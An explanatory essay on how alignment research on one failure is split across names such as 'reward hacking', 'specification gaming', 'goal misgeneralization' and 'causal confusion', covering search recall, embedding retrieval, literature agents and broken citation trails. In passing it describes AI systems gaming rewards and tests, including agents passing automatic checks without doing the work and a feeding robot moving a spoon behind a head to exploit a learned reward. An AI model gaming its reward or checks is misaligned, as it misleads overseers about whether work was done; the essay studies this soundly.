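Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five practical domains and found that the probability of two people favouring the same term was below 0.20 in every domain. Durusau (2010), in *Are You Designing a 10% Solution?*, reports that the data for an earlier paper by the same group included verbs for editing text, descriptions of common objects, category names for second-hand listings, and recipes. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, reports from the 1987 work that even when a system accepted 20 synonyms for one command, two people's choices coincided only about 80 per cent of the time. Brennan also reports that in an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command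 only 15 per cent of the time. Accepting more synonyms therefore makes matches more likely, including wrong ones.

These people were naming things without having read each other. Researchers have usually read some of the literature, so they should agree more often. Brennan's own experiments suggest how that agreement forms. Pairs of people who could not see each other talked until they had arranged picture cards in the same order. People in different conversations chose the same term for the same object only about 10 per cent of the time. Within a conversation, speakers settled on shared terms, and in about half of cases they kept using them even after a shorter word would have done. They were more likely to drop these terms with a new partner. A research group that talks mostly to itself may settle on a name in much the same way, though over years rather than minutes.

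Experienced searchers also disagree on search terms. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, reports a study by Saracevic and Kantor that compared pairs of searches written by different experienced searchers for the same question. The two searches were identical in only 1.5 per cent of 800 comparisons, and in 56 per cent they shared a quarter of their terms or less.

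Bates then put one question about free speech on the internet to the web search engine AltaVista in four wordings. One combined "freedom of speech" with "Internet", and another combined "First Amendment" with "Web". The first ten results for each wording gave 40 different addresses in all. She compared only the first ten, so a page missing from one list may have appeared lower in that search's results, but someone who reads only the first page would still miss it.

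### How much a search can miss without anyone noticing

The best-known measurement of this kind is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), which tested an IBM system that held just under 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, and each search went through rounds of revision until the lawyer declared in writing that it had reached that level.

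To find what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to hold relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests scored, precision averaged 79 per cent and recall 20 per cent. The recall figure is an upper limit because the samples covered only part of the collection, so true recall was probably lower.

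The lawyers had mistaken good precision for good recall, as the student might, because most of the documents they saw were relevant and they could not see the relevant ones their searches had missed. When Blair and Maron had a lawyer do five of the searches in person, average recall was somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The missed documents mostly used other words. One request concerned an accident that people had also called an "event", an "incident", a "situation" and a "difficulty". People who wrote about it critically said "accident", while those who may have been at fault preferred the vaguer words. Similarly, *Beyond Text* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts about how they research documents, lists political differences as one kind of terminology shift. Its example is rural communities that discuss small local power grids as a way to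 stop depending on big utilities, not as climate action. Names for AI failures can also imply a stance. "Hacking" sounds like misconduct by the system, while "misspecification" puts the fault with the designers.

In another search, for documents on "trap correction", Blair and Maron found that some authors called the same thing "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". The inventor's own documents called it the "Roman circle method", and people in a city that had tested it called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

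They also calculated how fast recall falls as a searcher adds required words. Suppose a query requires five words, the searcher thinks of each with probability 0.7, and each relevant document contains each with probability 0.7. If all of these are independent, the query finds 0.7¹⁰ of the relevant documents, or about 2.8 per cent. This estimate is too low because words on one topic tend to occur together, but recall still falls as required words are added.

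Blair and Maron argued that earlier tests had found full-text search satisfactory because they used fewer than 760 documents, whereas searchers of large collections have to narrow their queries and so miss relevant documents. Salton (1986), who had run one of the earlier tests, replied with a list of standard ways to raise recall, including reducing words to their stems and adding synonyms, related terms and broader terms. The IBM system already let users supply synonyms, but that helps only with synonyms the user knows.

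A lawsuit's letters and minutes are harder to search for than research papers, whose authors write abstracts to help people find them, so the 20 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to alignment. The searchers' mistake is still relevant, though. They were experts in the subject with time and a strong motive, and they believed they had found most of the documents when they had found a fifth.

### Measuring the mismatch of a single word

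In *Automatic term mismatch diagnosis for selective query expansion* (2012), Le Zhao and Jamie Callan measure this problem with the term mismatch probability, the share of relevant documents that do not contain a given search term. In the invented example, this probability is 0.4 for "reward hacking", since 40 of the 100 relevant papers lack that name, and 0.7 for "specification gaming".

In tests by Zhao and Callan (2010), an average query term was absent from 30 to 40 per cent of the relevant documents. The factors they give for why a word is likely to be missing include synonymy and how abstract the word is. Both are relevant to alignment vocabulary, which is full of abstract words with several synonyms.

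The 2012 paper uses these estimates to find the words in a query that are likely to make the search miss papers, and then adds alternatives only for those words. A query on reward hacking in chatbots might become ("reward hacking" OR "specification gaming") AND ("chatbot" OR "language model"). With good alternatives supplied by hand, this reduced users' effort by 33 per cent, but searchers have to supply the alternatives themselves.

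Keyword search works especially badly for people who can describe a thing but not name it. *Intended Target Identification for Anomia Patients with Gradient-based Selective Augmentation* (2025) compares the scores of BM25, a keyword ranking method, on several test collections. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. BM25 averaged 0.423 on a widely used set of 18 collections but scored 0.093 on a collection of "tip of the tongue" questions, in which people describe something whose name they can't recall.

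### Meaning-based search

Meaning-based search compares lists of numbers called embeddings, which a neural network produces from text. Training on many pairs of texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers, moves the embeddings of each pair closer together. At search time, the network converts the query into an embedding too. The search engine measures how close this embedding is to each document's, often by the angle between them when both are treated as arrows in space, and returns the nearest documents.

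A query such as "agent finds a loophole in its score" can therefore retrieve a paper that uses the term "reward hacking" and never the word "loophole". It might also find some of the 20 papers in the example that use no established name, which a keyword list would miss.

Embeddings can match a paraphrase, but the same property can make them confuse related ideas. Reward exploitation and goal misgeneralization both involve a capable system doing something its designers did not want, and descriptions of the two share much of their vocabulary, so a search for one may well return the other. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a review, describes how compressing a text into one list of numbers keeps its general meaning but often loses exact wording. In the work it reviews, embeddings are accurate for well-known people and places, but their accuracy drops quickly for rare ones,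 and on some kinds of question they do worse than keyword matching. They tend to identify what type of thing the answer is but confuse it with others of the same type. Recently coined names for AI failures are also rare, so embeddings may have the same trouble with them.

Differences in scope cause similar trouble. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) discusses systems that match scientific claims with evidence. When one uses a broad term and the other a narrower one, the similar wording makes it hard for models to tell the two apart. The paper cites a report that such mismatches occur in 44 per cent of the annotated examples in one test set. Many alignment terms are related in this way, such as reward hacking and reward tampering in the scheme that treats one as a part of the other.

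Embedding-based search also has a mathematical limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of different result sets an engine can return depends on how many numbers each embedding contains. If each embedding were a single number, papers and queries would be points on a line. With papers A, B and C in that order, a search for the two papers nearest a query could never return A and C without B. Longer embeddings allow more combinations, but still not all of them in a large collection. The paper also introduces LIMIT, a deliberately simple test based on this result, which even leading embedding models failed.

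It is unclear how much the limit matters for one alignment topic. It would matter most if the relevant papers lay far apart with many irrelevant papers between them, for example because some came from economics and others from research on game-playing agents.

### Literature agents

A literature agent is a language model that writes search queries, reads the results and writes new queries based on them. Such an agent should help a great deal when a phenomenon's names are well established. For example, many papers say that reward hacking is also known as specification gaming, and a model trained on such text can try the second name without anyone suggesting it.

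Published tests show that search agents help but still have low recall. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more than 1,000 computer-science topics and a collection of around a million papers. The agents did better than a single search, but the best system had a recall of 0.312 in its first 100 results and 0.352 over everything it returned, so it missed about two thirds of the papers it should have found. Agents that used more computation to plan their searches did not consistently find more.

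*TaxoBench* (2026) tested how many of the papers cited by experts seven research agents could find. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92 per cent, and no agent's precision exceeded 29.35 per cent. In a later test of three newer agents, the best recall rose to 25.14 per cent, mainly because the agents listed more papers, which lowered their precision. Models have improved quickly since some of these tests, and stronger ones may already do better.

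Scores like these rely on the reference lists people write, which *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues are not a reliable standard. It scored systems both by how many of the human references they found and by how relevant their results were to the topic, and the two measures disagreed systematically. It traced part of the gap to people's tendency to cite within their own network of co-authors. If people miss work published under a second name, their list omits it, and an agent that finds it gets no credit and may lose precision. A test built on reference lists therefore cannot show whether agents solve the problem of parallel names, and could give a good solution a low score.

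*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) uses a different standard, authors' own accounts of which earlier papers inspired their work. It also points out that agents see only the top few results a search engine returns for each query, so they can reason only about papers the engine has already ranked highly. The paper concludes that it "remains unclear" whether agents can find earlier work whose connection to a new idea is not visible in its wording.

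### New names and forum posts

New names are harder for a language model because it has read nothing about a name coined after its training ended, and it may not even know that the name refers to a familiar problem. *KoAGE* (2026) offers a distant parallel. It tested language models on newly coined Korean words. When the models saw only the word itself, their accuracy ranged from 27 to 37 per cent across three groups of words, and it tended to be higher when the parts of a word revealed its meaning. Showing the models the word in use helped. By that logic, "reward hacking" would be fairly easy to guess and "wireheading" hard, though nobody seems to have tested this on alignment terms.

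Medicine deals with new names by having indexers tag papers with standard terms from MeSH, a list of more than 30,000. According to *Measuring the relatedness between scientific publications using controlled vocabularies* (2026), such a vocabulary gives every concept exactly one term, so a search for "Hypertension" also finds papers that say "high blood pressure". Computer science has similar vocabularies, but they lag behind current research. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) tried to place the concepts in current AI papers in a merged computer-science vocabulary of 13,551 classes, and only about a quarter fitted, including 25.4 per cent of methods and 5.9 per cent of datasets and tools. Someone would have to add new alignment terms by hand and decide which are synonyms before such a vocabulary could help.

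Much alignment writing first appears on forums such as LessWrong. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* describes scholarly databases such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar as the backbone of large-scale literature search. These databases cover scholarly publications, so a tool that searches only them will usually miss a post published only on a forum, whatever words the query contains. An agent with access to the open web can reach such posts, but *ScholarQuest* and *TaxoBench* measure whether agents find papers, not how often they find the forum post where a name or an idea first appeared.

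### A search procedure that expands names

A searcher can reduce the loss by treating the names themselves as something to search for. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends searching in rounds, because the first papers reveal new terms, authors and references that guide the next search. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also recommends citations as a second route, since a paper may cite work it builds on even when the two use quite different words. Applied to parallel names, the procedure looks like this:

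1. Write one or two sentences that describe the behaviour without naming it. They serve later as the query for a meaning-based search and as a check on whether a paper is relevant.
2. Find three or four relevant papers from different years and different research areas. Read their introductions and related-work sections for phrases such as "also known as", and write down every other name. Glossaries and surveys are further sources.
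3. Sort the names. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system that screens papers for systematic reviews, keeps only synonyms as specific as the original term and treats broader or narrower terms as a separate decision about scope. It also drops ambiguous abbreviations. By its rules "specification gaming" would stay if the searcher considers it a synonym, "overoptimization" would need a deliberate choice, and "RH" would go.
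4. Search for each name separately and record how many new relevant papers it brings. Then search with the description from step 1. Search the forums separately.
5. Follow the references of the relevant papers backwards, and look up later papers that cite them.
6. Add any new names from these papers to the list and repeat steps 3 to 5. Stop when new names no longer yield new relevant papers.

Keeping the list saves work in the next search. Bates describes how professional searchers stored long lists of alternative terms joined by OR, which they called "hedges", and reused them whenever the topic came up. Furnas and colleagues, as quoted by Durusau, found that rich lists of aliases improved success rates by factors of three to five.

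The stopping rule fails when no paper on the list mentions a certain name or cites anyone who uses it. The procedure then never reaches that name, and the search seems complete. Blair and Maron found "Roman circle method" only because they came across the inventor's name.

A partial check is to ask someone from another research area for relevant papers and see how many of them the search found. If they list 25 and the search found 20 of those, its recall is probably somewhere near 80 per cent. This estimate is likely to be too high if that person learned the subject from the same papers as the searcher, because they will probably know the same names for the phenomenon.

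## How several names break citation trails

A reader who has run out of search terms can still follow citations, either backwards through a paper's references and then their references, or forwards to later papers that cite it. Following citations forwards requires a citation index, a database that collects reference lists and can show which later papers cite a given one.

A citation trail can survive a change of wording. *Scientific telephone* traces the claim that lichens dominate 8 per cent of the Earth's land surface. Over nearly 30 years, authors reworded the claim many times, and 76 papers gave an academic citation for it. In nine instances, the author cited neither of the two original sources, Larson and Ahmadjian. Some of these still led to one of the two through a chain of two to four citations. Others gave no source, so the trail ended there.

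Following references backward leads only to earlier works. Suppose a 2026 paper cites only Amodei and colleagues (2016) for the idea of reward hacking. The 2016 paper's reference list cannot lead a reader to the 2018 report that later authors credit with "reward tampering", or to the 2020 DeepMind post on "specification gaming". She would have to look through the papers that cite the 2016 paper. But that paper covers five safety problems, and authors cite it for all of them, so she would need to know the other names to pick out the relevant papers by title.

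### Citing only the source of one's own name

Authors who use a technical term usually cite a source for it, and the natural choice is the paper that introduced it. If they all cited only that source, papers on reward hacking would cite the 2016 paper, papers on specification gaming would cite the 2020 post, and few citations would connect the two groups.

Of the hypothetical 100 papers, 60 use the name "reward hacking". Suppose each paper cites the source of every name it uses and nothing else on the subject. A forward citation search from the source of "reward hacking" then finds the same 60 papers as a keyword search for the name. A student who follows citations to check her keyword search gets the same list and wrongly concludes that it is complete.

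Real reference lists are messier, but gaps like this do occur. Wang and Huang cite Amodei and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues for reward hacking. They also use the name "specification gaming" in their abstract and introduction, but they don't cite the DeepMind post. They name their "Goodhart regime" and "Campbell regime" after two scholars and cite neither. Readers therefore can't use the reference list to trace where those three terms came from.

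### Several "first" papers for one phenomenon

When a phenomenon has several names, each name has its own first paper, and credit is split among those papers. Reward exploitation has at least three names, introduced by separate works: the 2016 paper for "reward hacking", the 2018 report for "reward tampering" and the 2020 post for "specification gaming". Authors cite each work as the source of a term, but a reader can mistake one for the origin of the idea and not look for earlier work.

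Dividing a literature among several names also distorts citation counts. Many people choose what to read first by sorting papers by citation count. If 90 papers on one phenomenon split their citations equally among three founding papers, each founding paper has 30 citations and may rank below a less important paper on a subject with a single name.

### One paper under two titles

Sometimes a single paper uses more than one name for the same phenomenon. The paper in which Skalse and colleagues formally defined hackability has two titles, and the name in the title does not always match the name in the abstract.

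| Where the paper appears | Name in the title | Name in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |
| Website of the ICML conference | Reward gaming | Reward gaming |
| Proceedings page of the NeurIPS conference | Reward gaming | Reward hacking |
| A copy of the conference PDF | Reward hacking (but "reward gaming" in the file name) | Reward hacking |

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) has the same title on its proceedings and ICML pages, but it gives the first formal definition of "reward hacking" according to the proceedings page and of "reward gaming" according to the ICML page. The ICML page also has "ungameable" where the other versions have "unhackable". The keywords on the NeurIPS poster page include both names, so searching those keywords for either one would find the paper.

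In August 2024, the computer science bibliography dblp had separate records for the two titles. Its page for the paper's first author, *Joar Skalse*, lists "Reward Gaming" as a 2022 conference paper and "Reward Hacking" as a 2022 preprint. dblp normally keeps separate records for a preprint and its published version. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also has two records on the page, but their shared title shows that they belong together. Only the list of authors connects the renamed paper's two records on the page. Wang and Huang's reference to the paper combines the preprint's title with the conference's name, so it matches neither record exactly.

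In the second case, more than the title changed. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained game-playing agents that kept their skills in altered levels but pursued the wrong goal. In the best-known example, an agent learned to run to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin that was always there in training. The group then adopted the newer name for the failure, and the work appeared at ICML a year later as Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The order of authors had changed, James Le was no longer listed, David Krueger had joined, and the new first author's surname, Langosco in the preprint, had become Langosco Di Langosco. Both abstracts use the phrase "the first explicit empirical demonstrations", but they name the failure differently.

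A reader who finds both references could easily mistake them for studies by different groups and count one set of experiments as two independent pieces of evidence. The more usual risk with parallel names is that a reader misses a paper.

How databases treat the pair depends on how they match records. The preprint server keeps one identifier for all versions of a paper, and the current version has the newer title. In August 2024, dblp's page *Lauro Langosco di Langosco* still listed the preprint under its 2021 title, with the 2022 conference paper as a separate record, so the older record's link led to a paper with a different title. The author database CSAuthors, on its page *Lauro Langosco di Langosco*, also lists the two titles as two papers. It lists another of his papers, on the limits of training with human feedback, only once, although dblp has two records for that one too. Most likely,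 the software merges records with identical titles and fails to match them when a paper's title has changed.

If a citation index keeps separate records for a work's two titles, a forward search from either record finds only some of the later papers that cite the work. An index that merges the records finds all of them, but may display only one of the names. Having two titles does help with keyword searches, because a search for either name finds the work.

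### A ratio that measures the separation

Examples like these show that trails can break, but not how often. One way to measure it is to count citations between two groups of papers and compare the count with what one would expect if names made no difference:

separation ratio = observed citations from one group to the other ÷ expected citations from one group to the other

Suppose a researcher collects 100 papers on one phenomenon, 60 using one name and 40 using another. The larger group's papers make 300 citations to papers in the collection. If names did not matter, the citations would be divided in proportion to group size, and 40 per cent of them, or 120, would go to the smaller group. The researcher finds 30, so the ratio of actual to expected citations is 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25.

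A ratio of 1 would mean that the name makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 that the larger group never cites the smaller one. The smaller group's citations of the larger one need a separate calculation. If the smaller group makes 200 citations within the collection, 60 per cent of them, or 120, would be expected to go to the larger group. If 90 do, the ratio is 0.75. That pattern would suggest that people who use the less common name know the other literature fairly well, and that people who use the more common name know the smaller literature less well.

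The expected number is difficult to calculate. The figure of 120 is based on the assumption that every paper is equally likely to be cited, but a paper usually can't cite work published after it. Suppose 20 of the 40 papers in the smaller group appeared after every paper in the larger group. Only 80 papers were then available to cite, 20 of them in the smaller group. The expected number falls to a quarter of 300, or 75, and the ratio rises to 0.4. The shortfall shrinks from 90 citations to 45, so publication dates explain half of the original shortfall.

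Subject matter is harder to control for. A paper on game-playing agents and a paper on chatbots might rarely cite each other even if both used the name "reward hacking". A fair test would compare pairs of papers from similar years and on similar subjects, some sharing a name for the phenomenon and others not, and check whether the pairs with different names cite each other less. Any software used to measure how similar the papers are would have to ignore the names, for example by replacing each with the same placeholder. Otherwise it would rate papers as less alike because they use different names, which would hide the effect being tested.

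### The nearest real measurements

Nobody seems to have published this ratio for the names of an alignment failure. The closest design is the network analysis in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. In the co-authorship network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one community.

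They also found that 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could be connected through at most five co-authorship links. When they kept the network fixed and repeatedly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among its members at random, the average was 21.5 per cent. The observed-to-expected ratio is therefore about 0.79, much closer to 1 than the invented 0.25, though it is based on reachable pairs and not citations. A researcher could estimate the expected number for a separation ratio in the same way, by shuffling the names among papers and leaving the citations unchanged.

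Some of the study's other results look weaker next to their baselines. Roytburg and Miller call the links between the communities fragile because 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so much of this concentration comes from a few very prolific authors. The study also placed 51.0 per cent of the network's authors in a mixed category because their papers matched keywords from both lists.

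The study cannot isolate the effect of names, because safety and ethics researchers also differ in subject, method and choice of conference. Its data also would not show a split between the names for reward exploitation, because "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "Goodhart's law" are grouped under one heading in the list of safety keywords.

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that the result may also depend on how one sorts papers into groups. In their data, 609 papers counted as a mixture of safety and ethics. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, instead had a language model put each of 69,290 conference papers into exactly one class. They limited safety to highly capable systems and put the robustness of narrower models in a separate class. A study of names would face a similar choice over papers that mention one name in passing and use another throughout.

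*Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers* (Martínez and Mammola, 2021) examined 21,486 articles on caves, using a program to calculate the share of jargon in each title and abstract. Papers with a higher share had fewer citations. Martínez and Mammola chose cave research because it draws on many disciplines, is prone to specialised vocabulary, and has frequent disagreements over terms. According to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021), none of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title, and in almost all of them jargon made up less than 1 per cent of the abstract. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, also links common terms in abstracts to more citations, and advises authors to choose the terms most frequent in the related literature.

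These findings fit the idea that a newly coined name loses a paper some of its readers, but they do not establish it. Papers with more jargon may be on narrower subjects, which fewer people write about. In some other fields, papers with more jargon have more citations in total, though they nearly always have less influence outside their own field. A jargon word also need not have a synonym. Even if jargon did cause the loss, detecting fragmentation would require knowing whether the missing readers use another name for the same thing, and citation totals do not show that.

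### Papers that cite across the names

The reference lists of recent papers are evidence against a complete split. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 test tasks for computer-using agents in which an agent can pass the automatic check without doing the work properly, and uses the term "reward hacking". Readers can find work under three names directly from its reference list, which includes the 2016 paper usually credited with that term, the 2020 post on specification gaming, and a 2024 experiment on reward tampering in language models. The list does not include Skalse and colleagues, or the 2018 and 2019 work in which Everitt and others defined reward tampering.

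The reference list covers several names, which matters even more because the paper adds another. Its exploit category "constraint-loophole" is for behaviour that "Satisfies letter of spec, violates its intent". This is very nearly the definition of specification gaming, but only the reference list points to that older term.

Wang and Huang also cite work that uses different names. Besides the two sources on reward hacking, they cite Pan and others on the effects of reward misspecification, another name in the family.

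In one paragraph of their related-work section, Koch and colleagues mention that Leike and others had written about a "reward-result gap" without using the term "objective robustness", that Mikulik had drawn a related distinction, and that Hubinger then introduced the term. A reader who knows only one of these descriptions can find the other two from that paragraph.

These papers are few and not a random sample, so they can't show what the separation ratio would be. But they do show why a low ratio would not necessarily mean that readers are cut off. In the invented example, the larger group made 30 citations to the smaller one. If those came from 30 different papers, half of the papers in the larger group would cite the smaller one, and a patient reader would probably find one of them. If they all came from three survey papers, most readers would never see them. A study should therefore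 report both the ratio and the number of papers that contain at least one such citation.

Even papers that cite work under more than one name may have few references in common. Wang and Huang's paper and *Terminal Wrench* appeared within about a month of each other in 2026, and the only work they both cite is the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. A reader who starts from either reference list can get back to that paper, but to find the works on the other list, she has to search through everything that cites the 2016 paper for any of its five problems.

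## Missed earlier work and repeated experiments

When a paper repeats an idea or an experiment that someone had already published under another name, the difference in names makes an easy explanation. But authors overlook earlier work for other reasons too. They stop reading after the first page of results, or they see the older paper and judge it off the subject. A difference in names explains the gap only if four things are true:

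- The earlier work covers the same phenomenon.
- It was public before the later authors finished their paper.
- The later paper leaves it out.
- The wording hid it. A search in the later authors' words misses the earlier work, but would have found it if the earlier authors had used those words.

The condition about wording matters because differences in vocabulary can't explain why authors left out an older paper that their own search terms would easily find.

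### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's actions from the expert's observations. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed that a network can predict those actions very well and still fail at the task when it relies on a feature that accompanies the right action in the recordings but does not cause it.

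In their illustration, two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so the network that sees it can learn to brake when the light is on. In the recordings, that rule predicts the human driver almost perfectly. When the network drives, no human presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The network that sees only the road has to attend to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

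To test this, de Haan and colleagues used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Some policies received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Others learned from the same demonstrations without it. Both kinds predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings with almost no error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the extra input approached the expert's score. The policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the policies with the extra input predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse.

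De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in results that Wang and others had published on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and collided nearly twice as often (6.49 ± 5.72 collisions on average, against 3.38 ± 2.55). Because the collision counts varied so much, the difference in distance is more convincing. Three earlier driving projects, including Wang's, had reported that adding history made driving worse before the problem had a name. According to de Haan and colleagues, none of them had attributed it to the policy misidentifying what caused the demonstrator's actions.

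De Haan and colleagues used the term "causal confusion" throughout their May 2019 preprint. The final version has the same title but uses "causal misidentification" in the abstract and most of the text. Later authors mostly kept "causal confusion", the term in the title.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (NeurIPS 2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues describe what they consider the most common form of the problem. Suppose a recording of a car waiting at a red light and then driving off contains 600 decisions to brake or accelerate. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action gets all of them right except the one where the driver switches. Its training error is very low, but on the road it would never leave the light.

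Wen and colleagues expected this copycat problem wherever an expert's successive actions are similar and the policy can infer the previous action from its observations. They tested six simulated robots and trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the network's errors were about 3 to 38 times smaller for the cloned policies than for the experts, which means the clones had become more repetitive than the experts. Some cloned policies never got the Half-Cheetah, a running robot, to start moving.

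This second paper introduces a new name while acknowledging the older one. Wen and colleagues cite de Haan and colleagues, present the copycat problem as a special case of causal confusion, and mention that practitioners elsewhere had encountered it as "feedback loops". They also noticed that every earlier experiment involved copying the previous action, which let them design a simpler remedy for that case and compare it directly with the earlier method.

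### The claim to be first

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who studied agents that run to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin, wrote that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work" and claimed the first empirical demonstrations of it. They cited neither de Haan and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the paper that established the name, has 57 references and also cites neither.

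Two of the conditions are easy to check. Both imitation papers were public before the coin experiments first appeared in 2021, and neither later paper mentions them.

The difference in wording made the earlier work harder to find, though not impossible. The term "goal misgeneralization" did not yet exist in 2019 or 2020, so a search for it would have missed both papers. Both literatures use the broader phrase "distributional shift", but a search for that returns a huge number of papers. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues came close to the earlier work in other ways. They cite work on shortcuts and spurious correlations, and suggest that varied training might help a model learn "the true cause of the reward it receives". They also traced the idea through the alignment community's discussions, as far back as 2016. Their references cover the literature that a reader of the alignment forums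 would know, which did not include imitation learning for robots and cars.

The hardest question is whether the papers cover the same phenomenon. In both the brake-light car and the coin-running agent, some feature always accompanied success during training, the system came to rely on that feature, and in new conditions the feature no longer accompanied success. But Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more narrowly. A policy must earn little reward in the new conditions, and its behaviour there must be better explained as the pursuit of some goal than as a fixed rule that turns observations into moves. In a small grid world, their method for comparing these explanations gave a policy that walked reliably to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and a policy that got lost 0.0674.

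A Half-Cheetah that never moves is not pursuing anything, so by this standard it has lost its skills and does not show goal misgeneralization. The brake-light car is a borderline case because it still steers well, but "stop when the light is on" only governs braking and is hardly a goal.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also explains why it studies reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward. In that setting, a system's skills correspond roughly to its grasp of how the environment works, and its goal corresponds to the reward. The paper argues that the two are difficult to tell apart in supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning. Read narrowly, its claim to be the first to show trained agents keeping their skills but not their goal when conditions changed is therefore correct, since the imitation papers had not tried to show that. A sentence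 about causal confusion would still have helped readers, since the cause of the failure is much the same.

The omission is harder to defend for Shah and colleagues, who dropped the restriction to reinforcement learning and defined goal misgeneralization for any learning system. Their appendix includes ordinary image classifiers as examples. One classifier was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, so they describe its goal as "detect rulers". Another distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow. If a snow detector counts as goal misgeneralization, a network that brakes whenever the brake light is on should count too.

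Shah and colleagues also say they are the first to apply the idea of goal misgeneralization to changes in conditions that an agent causes itself. In one example, an agent trains on short games in which monsters are nearly always present, and it learns to gather shields. In longer games it destroys the monsters and then keeps gathering shields when it should be collecting apples. The claim is correct as worded, because it is only about applying the idea under that name. But de Haan and colleagues had already blamed the failures of cloned policies on changes that a policy causes by its own actions, and imitation researchers had worked on such changes for years before that. A reader who knows only Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper would think the setting was new.

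The tasks were different, so nobody repeated an experiment, but both 2022 papers missed a possible remedy. If a policy sees 10 features, each of which may or may not be a true cause of the right action, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues hide features at random during training, so that one network learns to act on any of these sets. They then let it act in the environment, or ask the expert about situations where the candidate policies disagree, and keep the set that works best. The 2022 papers instead recommend more varied training, though Shah and colleagues admit that designers would struggle to anticipate every kind of variety that matters.

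Neither 2022 paper compares its work with the older method, though the comparison was obvious. The method does not readily solve the newer problem, because it needs inputs that separate into meaningful features and either an expert or a measure of success in the new conditions. Wen and colleagues also describe the settings it was tested in as simplified.

### How later authors joined the two literatures

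One connection came from preference-based reward learning, which trains a reward model on people's choices between recorded behaviours, much as a chatbot's reward model is trained on ratings. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) asked whether the learned reward could itself be causally confused. They trained it on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks, and generated the comparisons from a known true reward so that they could check the result.

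| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on unseen comparisons | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot shows how this happens. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward increased as the spoon's distance in front of the mouth decreased. This gave a spoon behind the person's head a higher reward than one at the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon behind the head.

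"Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning" first appeared in April 2022. A later version, which cites work from 2023, has separate related-work paragraphs on reward hacking, causal confusion and goal misgeneralization. It cites de Haan and colleagues, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues, so a reader who knows one of the three literatures can find the other two. Tien and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, where the true reward is present throughout training and the policy still learns the wrong thing, from their own experiments, where the reward itself was learned wrongly. A system trained on preferences can therefore go wrong at both stages, and someone who fixes only the reward may still get a policy with the wrong goal. They also introduce the term "reward misidentification" for a reward that predicts people's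 choices well but leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimizes it.

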